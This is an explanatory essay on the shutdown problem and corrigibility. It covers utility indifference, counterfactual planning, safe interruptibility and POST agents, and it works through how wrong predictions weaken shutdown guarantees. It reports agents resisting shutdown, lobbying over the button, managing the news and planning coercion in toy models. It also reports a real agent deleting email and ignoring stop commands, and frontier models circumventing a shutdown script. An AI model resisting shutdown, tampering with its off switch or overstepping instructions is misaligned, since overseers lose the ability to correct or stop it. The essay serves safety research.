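# How shutdown and deference guarantees degrade when an agent's predictions are wrong

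## Shutdown guarantees and the predictions they use

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that switches off when people tell it to, does not interfere with their decision, and otherwise does its job well. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a program that sorts email. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts attempts to correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. Over about the past decade, they have proved *guarantees*, which are theorems stating that an agent that meets certain assumptions will accept shutdown, or will leave a decision to a person when it could have acted alone.

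Each of these theorems requires the agent or its designer to predict something: how likely shutdown is, what people want, what an action will do, or how a modified version of the agent will behave. Real agents get these predictions wrong, so the practical value of a guarantee depends on how much of it still holds when a prediction is wrong, and on how large the error can be before the agent's behavior changes.

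### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses a chess robot to argue that an agent with almost any goal should try to stay on. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. This holds for any goal that the robot can pursue better while running, even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off.

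Words like "want" and "believe" are shorthand here. In the sense used in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), an agent wants something if it acts as though it did. Shutdown becomes a problem with agents that can foresee it and can do something about it. Thornley points out that having a goal is not enough to create the problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, pursues victory very well, but it does not know that people could shut it down and cannot stop them, so they alone decide whether it shuts down.

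*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the intuition into a theorem. It models the world as a finite set of states, with shutdown as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, and a goal as a list of rewards, one per state. If the agent does best in the long run under some list by ending up shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could stay for good gives a list under which staying on is best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it, and a world with many places to stay offers many such swaps. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while survival keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward lists therefore favour survival, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

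The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in finite, fully observable worlds. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, whereas designers choose goals with some care. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds the more basic objection that survival can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it, because agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would still not rob a bank to get it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the argument alone shows advanced AI will resist shutdown. It matters less for the guarantees, because they are meant to remove the reason to resist in the cases where it does arise, and nobody can yet predict which cases those will be.

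### Five requirements and a model with three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the problem in the form that most later work uses. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask what its *utility function* would have to look like, that is, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goals. They set five requirements:

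1. The utility function gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and *successors* (later versions of itself, or new agents that it creates) only if they obey shutdown commands too.
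5. In every other respect, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

Without the fifth requirement the problem would be nearly trivial, since an agent that never does anything causes no difficulty at shutdown. The "ordinary goal" is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. Soares and colleagues assume it may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. They knew of no design that met all five requirements.

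Their model of the situation has three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. Then the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, $o$, which tells it which of the two happened. Finally the agent takes a second action, $a_2$. To choose the first action, the agent works out the *expected utility* of each option: the average of the utilities that might result, with each one weighted by its probability. In symbols, it picks the $a_1$ that makes this sum largest:

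$$\sum_{o} p(o\,;a_1)\cdot U(a_1,\,o,\,A_2(a_1,o))$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, and $A_2(a_1,o)$ is the second action the agent will take after taking action $a_1$ and observing $o$. The term $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the agent's prediction of how likely it is to observe $o$ after taking $a_1$, and it may be wrong. Thornley, whose framework is similar, stresses that the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, not objective chances.

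Whether an agent leaves its shutdown button alone can depend on how likely it thinks a press is. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 units of utility if it works through its shift and 0 if someone stops it. It can leave the button alone or block it with a pallet, which takes work that reduces the utility of a full shift to 9. The robot forecasts a 30% chance that someone presses the button if it is clear, and 10% if it is blocked. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and blocking it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot blocks it. If only the first forecast changes, from 30% to 15%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, so the robot doesn't block it.

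In general, write $p$ for the forecast chance of a press with the button clear, $q$ for the chance with the button blocked, $v$ for the utility of carrying on, $s$ for the utility of shutdown and $c$ for the cost of blocking. The robot blocks the button when

$$(p-q)(v-s) > (1-q)\,c.$$

With the numbers above, the robot obstructs the button when it forecasts more than a 19% chance of a press. If the true chance is 30% but the robot believes it is 15%, it leaves the button clear only because it is mistaken, and it will stop doing so once it learns the true chance. A robot that makes the opposite mistake obstructs people who would rarely have tried to stop it. Changing $s$ can also change whether the inequality holds. *Utility indifference* uses this by giving the agent enough utility on shutdown that it expects neither gain nor loss from the button, though calculating the right amount also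 requires a forecast.

### Four kinds of error

The probabilities $p(o\,;a)$ make up the agent's *world model*, and the difference between them and the true probabilities is *model error*. Some of that error concerns the physical world. For example, a robot might block a doorway because it wrongly believes that nobody needs to go through it to reach the off switch.

Errors about people do a different kind of damage. In the three-step model, people only press a button or leave it alone, so the agent can misjudge them only by getting the probability of a press wrong. Other guarantees depend on more predictions about people. In the off-switch game, for instance, the agent practises *deference*, meaning that it leaves the decision to a person because it expects that person to know better than it does whether a plan is good. An error about the person's judgement then matters as much as an error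 about what they will do.

The agent can also be wrong about its own later behaviour. To value a first action, it has to predict what it will do at the last step. This error is easy to miss in the formula because the utility term already contains the correct answer, $A_2(a_1,o)$. Thornley states the assumption openly as Backward Induction, under which the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step after each action and each resulting state, and uses those predictions to decide what to do now. Thornley also considers building agents that violate the assumption but finds little promise in it, since such an agent would not think even one step ahead and could hardly be useful. A useful agent therefore has to do this *self-prediction*, well or badly, and it becomes harder when the first action changes the agent itself.

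An agent may have all its probabilities right and still choose badly. A chess player short of time can see the whole board, know the rules, want to win, and still overlook a mate in two. In the formula, this *optimisation error* occurs at the step of picking the action with the largest sum. The theorems assume that the agent finds that action. This assumption is harmless when there are only a handful of options, but an agent choosing among millions of possible plans will examine only a few of them.

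Experience corrects some of these mistakes. The commuter, for example, learns by taking the express once. But experience does not correct *misspecification*, where none of the hypotheses the agent can consider is true. For example, a coin might land heads 60% of the time, while the person tossing it considers only that it is fair or two-headed. After seeing one tail, they will conclude that the coin is fair, and no further tosses will change their mind.

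### Resisting the off switch and breaking it by accident

The warehouse robot with its pallet has an *incentive* to resist shutdown, meaning that it expects to gain from preventing it. Most of the theory deals with this failure. But people can also lose control of an agent that has no such incentive. Suppose a household robot unplugs a router to vacuum behind it, and the router carries the robot's stop signal. The off switch no longer works, even though the robot gained nothing by cutting the signal and may not have known it was doing so.

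The five requirements barely cover accidents of this kind. Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report the damage, but their formal list omits this. The three-step model could not express it anyway, because it treats the agent's observation as the button press and so cannot represent a press that never reaches the agent. A robot could fully satisfy requirements 1 to 3 even if its shutdown button were disconnected.

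An incident from February 2026 comes close to the accidental case. Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes as an alignment director at Meta, had connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going until she ran to the computer that hosted it. Nothing in the incident requires the agent to have had a motive to stay on. The lost instruction explains the deletions,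 but Yue's account leaves open why the stop messages had no effect.

It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone which failure has occurred. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Much of this may have been confusion about which instruction took priority, rather than an incentive to avoid shutdown. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the figure to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, and a team at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how they should shut themselves down. Confusion explains Grok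 4's behaviour less well, because it still got around the shutdown in 72% of trials after the instruction to comply, though this fell to 2% after an instruction that shutdown outranked everything else.

The distinction matters because greater capability affects the two failures differently. An agent with an incentive to resist shutdown becomes more dangerous as its predictions improve, since it will find more ways to act on the incentive. For an agent without that incentive, better predictions make it possible to foresee that unplugging the router will cut the stop signal. But it may still unplug the router, because it may have no incentive to protect its off switch either.

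### Robustness to scaling down

A safety argument that works only for an agent that predicts and chooses extremely well offers little protection while agents are merely good at both. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) calls a design *robust to scaling down* if it does not depend on the AI being sufficiently powerful, and robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI staying weak. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only the actions that the predicted people would approve of. With perfect predictions, it does what the real people would endorse. With weaker predictions, it gets people wrong, the errors multiply as it stacks many predicted people together, and it may end up pursuing something close to a random goal. Garrabrant does not expect any design to keep working at every level of ability, so the realistic aim is a design that "fails gracefully".

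The warehouse robot example shows why that can be hard to arrange. With a forecast of 20%, the robot values blocking the button at 8.1 and leaving it alone at 8.0. With a forecast of 18%, the values are 8.1 and 8.2. An error of two percentage points therefore loses the robot only about 0.1 by its own measure, but it determines whether the people who need the button can reach it. An agent can thus act almost optimally by its own measure and still fail to do what the guarantee was meant to ensure.

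Researchers have not always given robustness to scaling down much weight. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, opens with its author admitting to having long overlooked the property's value while treating the importance of robustness to scaling up as obvious. One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* argued that there is no strong reason for concern if tests show that a component is well above the level of ability at which the whole system would fail. That is reasonable if the tests resemble the conditions of use and that level is known. Yue's agent had passed such a test, but the test inbox was too small to trigger the step that later erased her instruction.

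## Payments that make an agent indifferent to shutdown

The warehouse robot blocks its button because a full shift is worth 10 units of utility to it and shutdown is worth 0. Utility indifference removes that reason by giving the robot extra utility for shutting down, but somebody has to forecast the right amount.

### Why a fixed payment fails

Suppose the designers fix the utility of shutdown, $s$, in advance. With its original forecasts of 30% and 10%, the robot blocks the button whenever $s$ is below 5.5. Soares and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1: if an action costs the agent something but makes a press less likely, there is a threshold, $\zeta$, and the agent prefers that action whenever the payment is below it. In the letters used earlier for the robot, the threshold is

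$$\zeta = v - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{p-q} = 10 - \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.2} = 5.5.$$

Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that an agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely whenever the payment for shutdown is above some threshold. Suppose the robot can alarm its supervisors by toppling a shelf, which loses it 1 unit and raises the chance of a press from 30% to 80%. It topples the shelf if the payment for shutdown is more than 10.4. Soares and colleagues consider this failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

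If the payment is between 5.5 and 10.4, the robot neither blocks the button nor topples the shelf, but only because either action would reduce its payoff by 1. If the penalty were 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.55 and 10.04. As the penalty approaches zero, the safe range narrows to 10, which is what the robot would get by carrying on.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same pattern in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 units of reward for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it does best by building electric cars. At any time it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven rewards, from 0.5 to 3.5, for each electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was below 2, for an earlier press when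 it was above 2, and not at all when it was exactly 2.

Thornley proves a similar theorem without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. As Thorstad restates it, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it predicts will happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it predicts will happen with one. Thorstad objects that the theorem assumes the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, which may be false of an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent would count tampering itself as bad, which would widen the range of safe payments.

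### A payment that follows the agent's expectations

A fixed payment of 10 suits the robot only because its shift is always worth 10. Usually the value of carrying on depends on what the agent has already done, and some shutdowns go better than others. Soares and colleagues therefore use two utility functions: $U_N$ for the agent's ordinary goal and $U_S$ for shutting down well. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If somebody does, it gets $U_S$ plus a correcting term, $f(a)$, which depends on its first action, $a$:

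$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a]$$

Here $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a]$ is the utility the agent expects from its ordinary goal if it takes action $a$ and nobody presses the button. Adding this amount removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down anyway, which removes its reason to cause a press.

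After a press, the agent does whatever $U_S$ favours. Its utility function also contains $f$, but $f$ is fixed by the time the agent takes its last action, and adding the same amount to every option does not change which is best. The definition of $f$ is therefore not circular, even though it uses the value of shutdown, which depends on what the agent does after the press.

To see what the payment does to the first action, write $v_N(a)$ for $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a]$. Without a press, the agent expects $v_N(a)$. With a press, it expects

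$$E[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a] + f(a) = v_N(a).$$

The action is worth $v_N(a)$ whether or not the button is pressed, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its value. By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers the action with the higher $v_N$ and will not give up any of that value to change the chance of a press. Leaving the button clear is now worth 10 to the robot and blocking it is worth 9, whether the robot forecasts a 15% or a 30% chance of a press.

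The forecast that decided whether the unpaid robot would block its button therefore no longer matters. But the agent now plans as if the button won't be pressed, and it has no reason to make its successors obey shutdown. The guarantee also now depends on a different forecast, of how much continuing and shutting down would each be worth.

### Whose forecast sets the payment

The proof of Theorem 4 uses one set of probabilities throughout. If the agent calculates $f$ from the same beliefs it uses to choose its actions, it expects the same value whether it carries on or is shut down, even when those beliefs are false. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks its shift is worth 12. It expects 12 either way, so it still has no reason to touch the button.

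Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of the world and uses it. They add that if the agent's estimate differs from the truth, all of the paper's calculations should use the agent's estimate. This applies even when the designers have a more accurate figure, because the payment has to balance the agent's own expectations.

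Now suppose that the payment comes from the designers, from a separate program, or from a forecast that the agent made yesterday. Let $e$ be the difference between this payment and the one that the agent's current beliefs would give. A press is then worth $v_N(a) + e$ to the agent, so the expected utility of an action becomes

$$E[U;\,a] = v_N(a) + p(\text{press};\,a)\cdot e.$$

If $e$ is the same for every action, changing the chance of a press by $d$ is worth $d$ times the size of $e$. With an underpayment of 5, for example, the agent will resist shutdown by cutting the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1 if it has to give up less than 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units to do so. With an overpayment of 5, it would give up to 1.5 units to raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.4. This calculation follows from the definitions and is not a theorem in Soares and colleagues' paper.

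Because $d$ can't be more than 1, a payment error does no harm of this kind if it is smaller than the least value the agent must give up to influence the button. But the payment has to match the value of everything the agent expects to achieve by carrying on, which may be very large. If that value is 10,000 units, a 1% underpayment makes it worth 30 units to the agent to cut the chance of a press by 0.3. The problem is likely to be worse with a more capable agent, because it can achieve more by carrying on and can probably find ways to interfere that require giving up less.

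The error may also differ between actions. Suppose a separate program sets the robot's payment and mistakes empty boxes on the shelves for stock. The robot loses 1 unit of real work by stacking empty boxes, but its payment rises by 5 units. With a 30% chance of a press, the increase is worth 1.5 units on average, which is more than the robot loses. It therefore stacks empty boxes, and it now also has a reason to want a press.

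One of Holtman's simulations deliberately gave the car-factory agent only 90% of the correction. The agent then gave a little weight to what would happen after the button press, enough for it to build a second assembly line that could be stopped. But it also began to lobby weakly for a later press.

Even a perfect payment only makes the agent indifferent to interfering with its shutdown button, so it has no reason to avoid interfering. When Holtman gave the agent a way to press or disable the button, the agent left it alone if interfering would reduce that step's output by 1%, and interfered if that would raise output by 1%. If interfering didn't change output, the agent might do either. Holtman therefore recommends making interference physically difficult. For example, an operations centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a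 button press. The agent could then disable the button only by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. Making interference harder also increases the payment error that the design can tolerate.

### Payments that go out of date

A payment that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown at the start can become wrong when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by continuing to run, so the original payment is too small and the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If its prospects get worse instead, the payment is too large and the agent has a reason to cause the button to be pressed.

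Suppose the robot's payment stays at 10 while a new order raises the value of carrying on to 30. The payment is 20 too low, so the robot gains an expected 6 units by cutting the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1. If instead a conveyor breaks and carrying on is worth only 4, the payment is 6 too high, and the robot gains an expected 1.8 units by raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.4.

This problem doesn't appear in the three-step model because the agent acts only once before the button is pressed or left alone. Over a longer run, each action and observation can change what the agent expects, so $f$ must include a bonus and a penalty for every partial history (the sequence of actions and observations so far). With ten possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about ten trillion such histories after ten steps, too many for anyone to write out the payments in advance.

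In Holtman's solution, which builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, the agent calculates the payment when someone presses the button. The payment is what an agent with the ordinary goal would go on to earn from that point, minus what an agent with the shutdown goal would earn. In Holtman's comparison, the car-factory agent lobbied at all five levels of lobbying power without this payment, but never lobbied with it. With the payment, people pressed the button when they would have pressed it anyway.

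The agent must also keep the payment rule in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar payment to move an agent from one goal to another. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to people who wear them. Without a payment, it gives everyone a wristband, because this raises its expected reward per guest from about 0.50 to 0.99. The payment cancels the gain from the extra sales. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete this payment without gaining or losing anything. They suggest making the payment slightly inexact so that the agent has a small incentive to keep it. Because this inexactness is a deliberate payment error, it has to be small.

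Holtman instead treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, where events or the agent could change it. The agent judges such changes by its current reward function, and by that measure a later version of itself without the payment would waste output on lobbying. This gives it a limited reason to keep the payment. In the simulation, Holtman added a "Bribal Cat" that offered the agent extra petrol cars for removing the payment. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 units for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites, and give in to threats that are not very credible.

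Holtman argues that the completed design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, provided that the agent can keep its reward function intact and that people make the button hard to tamper with. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five across a class of worlds where, among other things, it can overwrite its own rewards.

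### When using the agent's own beliefs is not enough

Holtman's main proofs concern an agent that predicts perfectly, and the simulated agent does so by running a copy of its world. Holtman says the proofs also hold for an agent that is still learning, as long as its estimates at each moment are consistent enough with one another, even if they are inaccurate. This agrees with the argument that shared false beliefs cancel out, but the cancellation fails in some cases.

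In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to blow up an AI if it turns against people, and makes the AI indifferent to the explosion with compensation calculated from the AI's own probabilities. If the AI becomes certain that the triggering event will happen, the compensation depends on the average value of worlds the AI considers impossible, and the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong therefore prefers a trigger such as a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed and whose result the AI cannot work out in advance.

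The same problem affected Soares and colleagues' correcting term when Holtman tested it in simulation. The guarantee failed because the agent could foresee the button press with certainty, which left the expected utility given no press undefined. Holtman set that value to zero, and the agent went back to lobbying.

Removing the conditions "given a press" and "given no press" from the formula helped, but the formula then counted the agent's last action before the press a second time. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars, they were worth +18 under the ordinary goal and −18 under the shutdown goal, so the subtraction produced an unearned bonus of 36 units. With enough lobbying power, the agent lobbied to collect the bonus sooner. Holtman's own correction avoids this by starting from the moment of the press.

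A false belief about physics can make even that correction fail. To calculate the payment, the agent imagines an agent with only the shutdown goal in its place, and subtracts what that agent would earn. Suppose the real agent builds a device that reads the reward function in its computer and sabotages electric-car production only if it finds the pure shutdown goal. The device goes off only in the imagined case, because the real agent has a different reward function. This lowers the amount subtracted and so raises the payment. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

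Even if designers shielded the agent's computer so that no device could read its reward function, an agent with a mistaken model of physics might believe that a detector could. Holtman notes that this belief alone is enough to raise the payment. Holtman's improved version removes the loophole by changing the calculation so that the real and imagined agents have the same reward function in the world.

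Optimisation error could cause a similar mismatch. An agent might search thousands of plans when deciding what to do, but only a few when estimating the reward it would have received by carrying on. The payment for shutdown would then be too small. Using the same world model in both calculations is therefore not enough unless the agent also searches equally well in both.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the compensation in these methods as "finely tuned". In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make the tuning less delicate. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no need to resist in more elaborate ways. The agent then receives, for each action, the value it predicts the action would have if it refused corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It gets this reward as soon as it chooses the action and does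 not care about later rewards.

An error in that prediction can't make refusing shutdown more attractive than accepting it, because the same predicted value applies to both. But it can still make the wrong action look best. In Hudson's example, an agent can walk straight to its target or make a detour to a button that disables shutdown requests. If it overestimates the value of the detour by more than it loses by making it, it will disable the requests. Hudson therefore says that disrupting the channel for corrections must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

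## Agents that plan as if shutdown will not happen

Soares and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that an agent whose utility function compensates it for shutdown chooses its first action exactly as an agent would if it had only the ordinary goal and believed nobody would press the button. The compensated agent may correctly predict a press and still choose whatever would be best if no press were coming.

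Other designs achieve something similar without compensating the agent, by leaving shutdown out of what it learns, plans or compares. If the agent misjudges how likely shutdown is, this does little or no harm, because it doesn't use that forecast. But it still uses other forecasts, and planning on a false assumption causes problems of its own.

### An arm that presses the button on tails

Soares and colleagues show one of these costs with a coin toss. The agent's ordinary goal gives it 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can simply watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that will press its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The arm has no effect on the coin, so building it looks pointless. But the agent values each action $a$ by what it expects given that the button stays unpressed:

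$$10\cdot p(\text{heads}\mid\text{no press};\,a) + 0\cdot p(\text{tails}\mid\text{no press};\,a)$$

If the agent only watches, the lack of a press is no evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads is 0.5 and watching is worth 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads given no press is 1. Building the arm is then worth 10, so the agent builds it.

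This happens because, when the button is pressed, the agent is paid what it would have expected to get without a press. With the arm in place, that is always 10 units, so the agent gets 10 even when the coin lands tails. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news prevented the bad news.

Long odds make the problem worse. If the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 10 units, the gamble is worth 0.01 to it when it only watches the result. If it sets up an arm to press the shutdown button after every loss, the gamble becomes worth 10, because the agent plans as if the button will not be pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behavior after a disappointment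 to make people press it. And if it expects people to shut it down after what it counts as good news, it has a reason to make them less likely to do so.

Even an unreliable arm is valuable to the agent. If the arm fails to press the button on a fraction $r$ of tails, the probability of heads given no press is $1/(1+r)$, and the arm is worth $10/(1+r)$, which is about 6.7 when $r = 1/2$. So although the agent ignores how likely a press is overall, its choices depend heavily on which events it predicts will come with a press.

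### Learning from interrupted work

A learning agent may come to treat interruptions as part of its task and learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addresses this problem. Hudson describes their agent as pursuing its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shutting down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) groups this paper with work on learning agents that do not resist when people modify their actions, which can include shutting them down.

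How a learner updates its estimates determines whether it avoids interruptions. Suppose the warehouse robot can work at the loading dock, where an uninterrupted session is worth 10, or in a back room, where a session is worth 6. Staff interrupt half of its dock sessions by sending it to its charger, which is worth 0.

Sarsa, a standard learning method, updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. Its estimate for the dock will be about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot will move to the back room. If the robot could lock the staff out of the dock for a penalty of 1 unit, it would do that instead, because an uninterrupted session would then be worth 9.

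Q-learning, another standard method, updates each estimate as if the agent will next take the action that looks best, even if it then does something else. The best action at the dock is to carry on working, so Q-learning values the dock at 10 however often the staff interrupt. Locking the staff out is worth only 9, so the robot has no reason to do it.

This holds only in the long run. Q-learning's estimates settle on the right values if there are finitely many situations and the agent keeps trying every action in each of them. The staff must therefore let the robot finish some of its dock sessions, or it would never learn that carrying on is worth 10. Until the estimates settle, the robot might lock the staff out because it has misjudged what doing so is worth.

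Hudson points out that Orseau and Armstrong's approach applies only when the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The dock example suggests one reason. If the robot can see that a stop signal is on, then being at the dock with the signal on becomes a separate situation. The robot always goes to its charger in that situation, so it never learns what carrying on would be worth. It learns that the signal leads to 0, so it again has a reason to avoid the signal.

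### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) puts the false assumption in a separate model. The agent learns to predict the real world from its observations, then uses those predictions to build a "planning world" in which pressing the stop button does not stop it. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. A separate rule makes the real agent do nothing further once someone presses the real button. The agent may predict a press when it plans, but the press would not stop it in the planning world, so it has no direct reason to prevent one.

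Assuming that the button does nothing when pressed differs from assuming that nobody will press it, as the coin example shows. In the planning world, the arm presses the button on tails, nothing happens, and the agent still gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, or less if building it uses any resources. Soares and colleagues had suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news.

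The agent still has to predict almost everything else. Perfect learning is generally impossible in a complex environment, so Holtman asks only for "reasonable" learning, in which the agent's predictions eventually meet some chosen standard, such as a minimum score on a benchmark. But an agent can pass a benchmark and still be wrong about one important cable. Holtman describes a failure in which the agent has learned something false about how the world works, so the best action in the planning world damages the real stop mechanism as a side effect. An agent that tries random actions to learn could also damage the mechanism.

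Accurate predictions about people create a different danger. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. An agent that predicts people well will see that the threat is more likely to work if it first blocks their access to the stop button, while a less accurate one might never find this plan. The accurate agent therefore has an indirect reason to block the button, even though the button can't stop it in the planning world.

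Holtman adds a rule that stops the agent if the value it expects to achieve goes above a set limit. A coercive plan that the agent expects to achieve a lot might trigger this rule before the agent takes the first step. But the rule uses the agent's own estimate, so it could fail if the agent underestimates how much the plan would achieve.

Disabling the button in the planning world can also distort the agent's predictions about people. Holtman recounts simulations of a related design in which people correct the agent's goal through an input terminal. The terminal did not work in the planning world, so the people there attacked the agent. The real people had a working terminal, but the agent still acted on a plan made for the imaginary conflict.

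### Comparing only lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which changes an agent's preferences but not its world model. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST agent may prefer a one-day life with five paperclips to a one-day life with four. But it has no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life, however many paperclips each contains, and would choose between them at random.

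This does not mean the agent chooses at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, an agent can only make some running times more likely than others. Thornley argues that a competent agent will assign some probability to every possible running time, whatever it does, because no later evidence could raise a probability once it was set to zero.

Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel decides the flavor. A customer with no preference between the flavors won't pay a dollar to make one more likely. If competent agents behave the same way, POST leads to *Neutrality*, which means the agent never gives anything up just to make some running times more likely than others.

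In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 90% chance of stopping. If it resists, it doesn't make that first paperclip, but its chance of stopping early falls to 10%. In either case, it makes 2 paperclips later if it is still running. On average it makes 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so an ordinary agent resists.

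For each running time, a neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it. If it stops early, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip and resisting gives it 0. If it keeps running, allowing shutdown gives it 3 and resisting gives it 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it.

Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for a short life and another is better for a long one, as with most investments. Thornley therefore adds further conditions and derives *Neutrality+*. The agent now picks the action $X$ with the largest total

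$$\sum_i u_i(X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is what the agent expects from the action if it runs for exactly $i$ steps, and $u_i$ is its utility function for lives of that length. The probability of each length does not appear. Designers can also use training to set the scales of these utility functions, for example to make a paperclip count for more in a long life than in a short one.

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn the underlying preferences. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press buttons that extended the game. The agents learned to make each possible game length almost equally likely and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. The scores for these two abilities do not measure what the agents would do if they wrongly predicted the consequences of resisting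 shutdown.

### Which mistakes can make the agent resist

A Neutrality+ agent is affected by errors about what it will achieve in each running time, but not by errors about the chance of shutdown, as long as it gives every running time a nonzero probability. The table starts with Thornley's example and changes one forecast at a time. Each paperclip counts the same however long the agent runs.

| Forecast | Average paperclips if it allows shutdown | Average paperclips if it resists | Neutrality+ total if it allows shutdown | Neutrality+ total if it resists |
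|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Resisting leaves an 80% chance of stopping early | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| The agent makes 10 paperclips if it resists and runs on | 1.2 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

Raising the chance of stopping early from 10% to 80% changes the ordinary agent's decision but not the Neutrality+ agent's. The Neutrality+ agent does resist when the number of paperclips after successful resistance is raised from 2 to 10. It resists whenever it expects more than 4, so if the true number is 2, overestimating it by just over 2 makes the agent resist.

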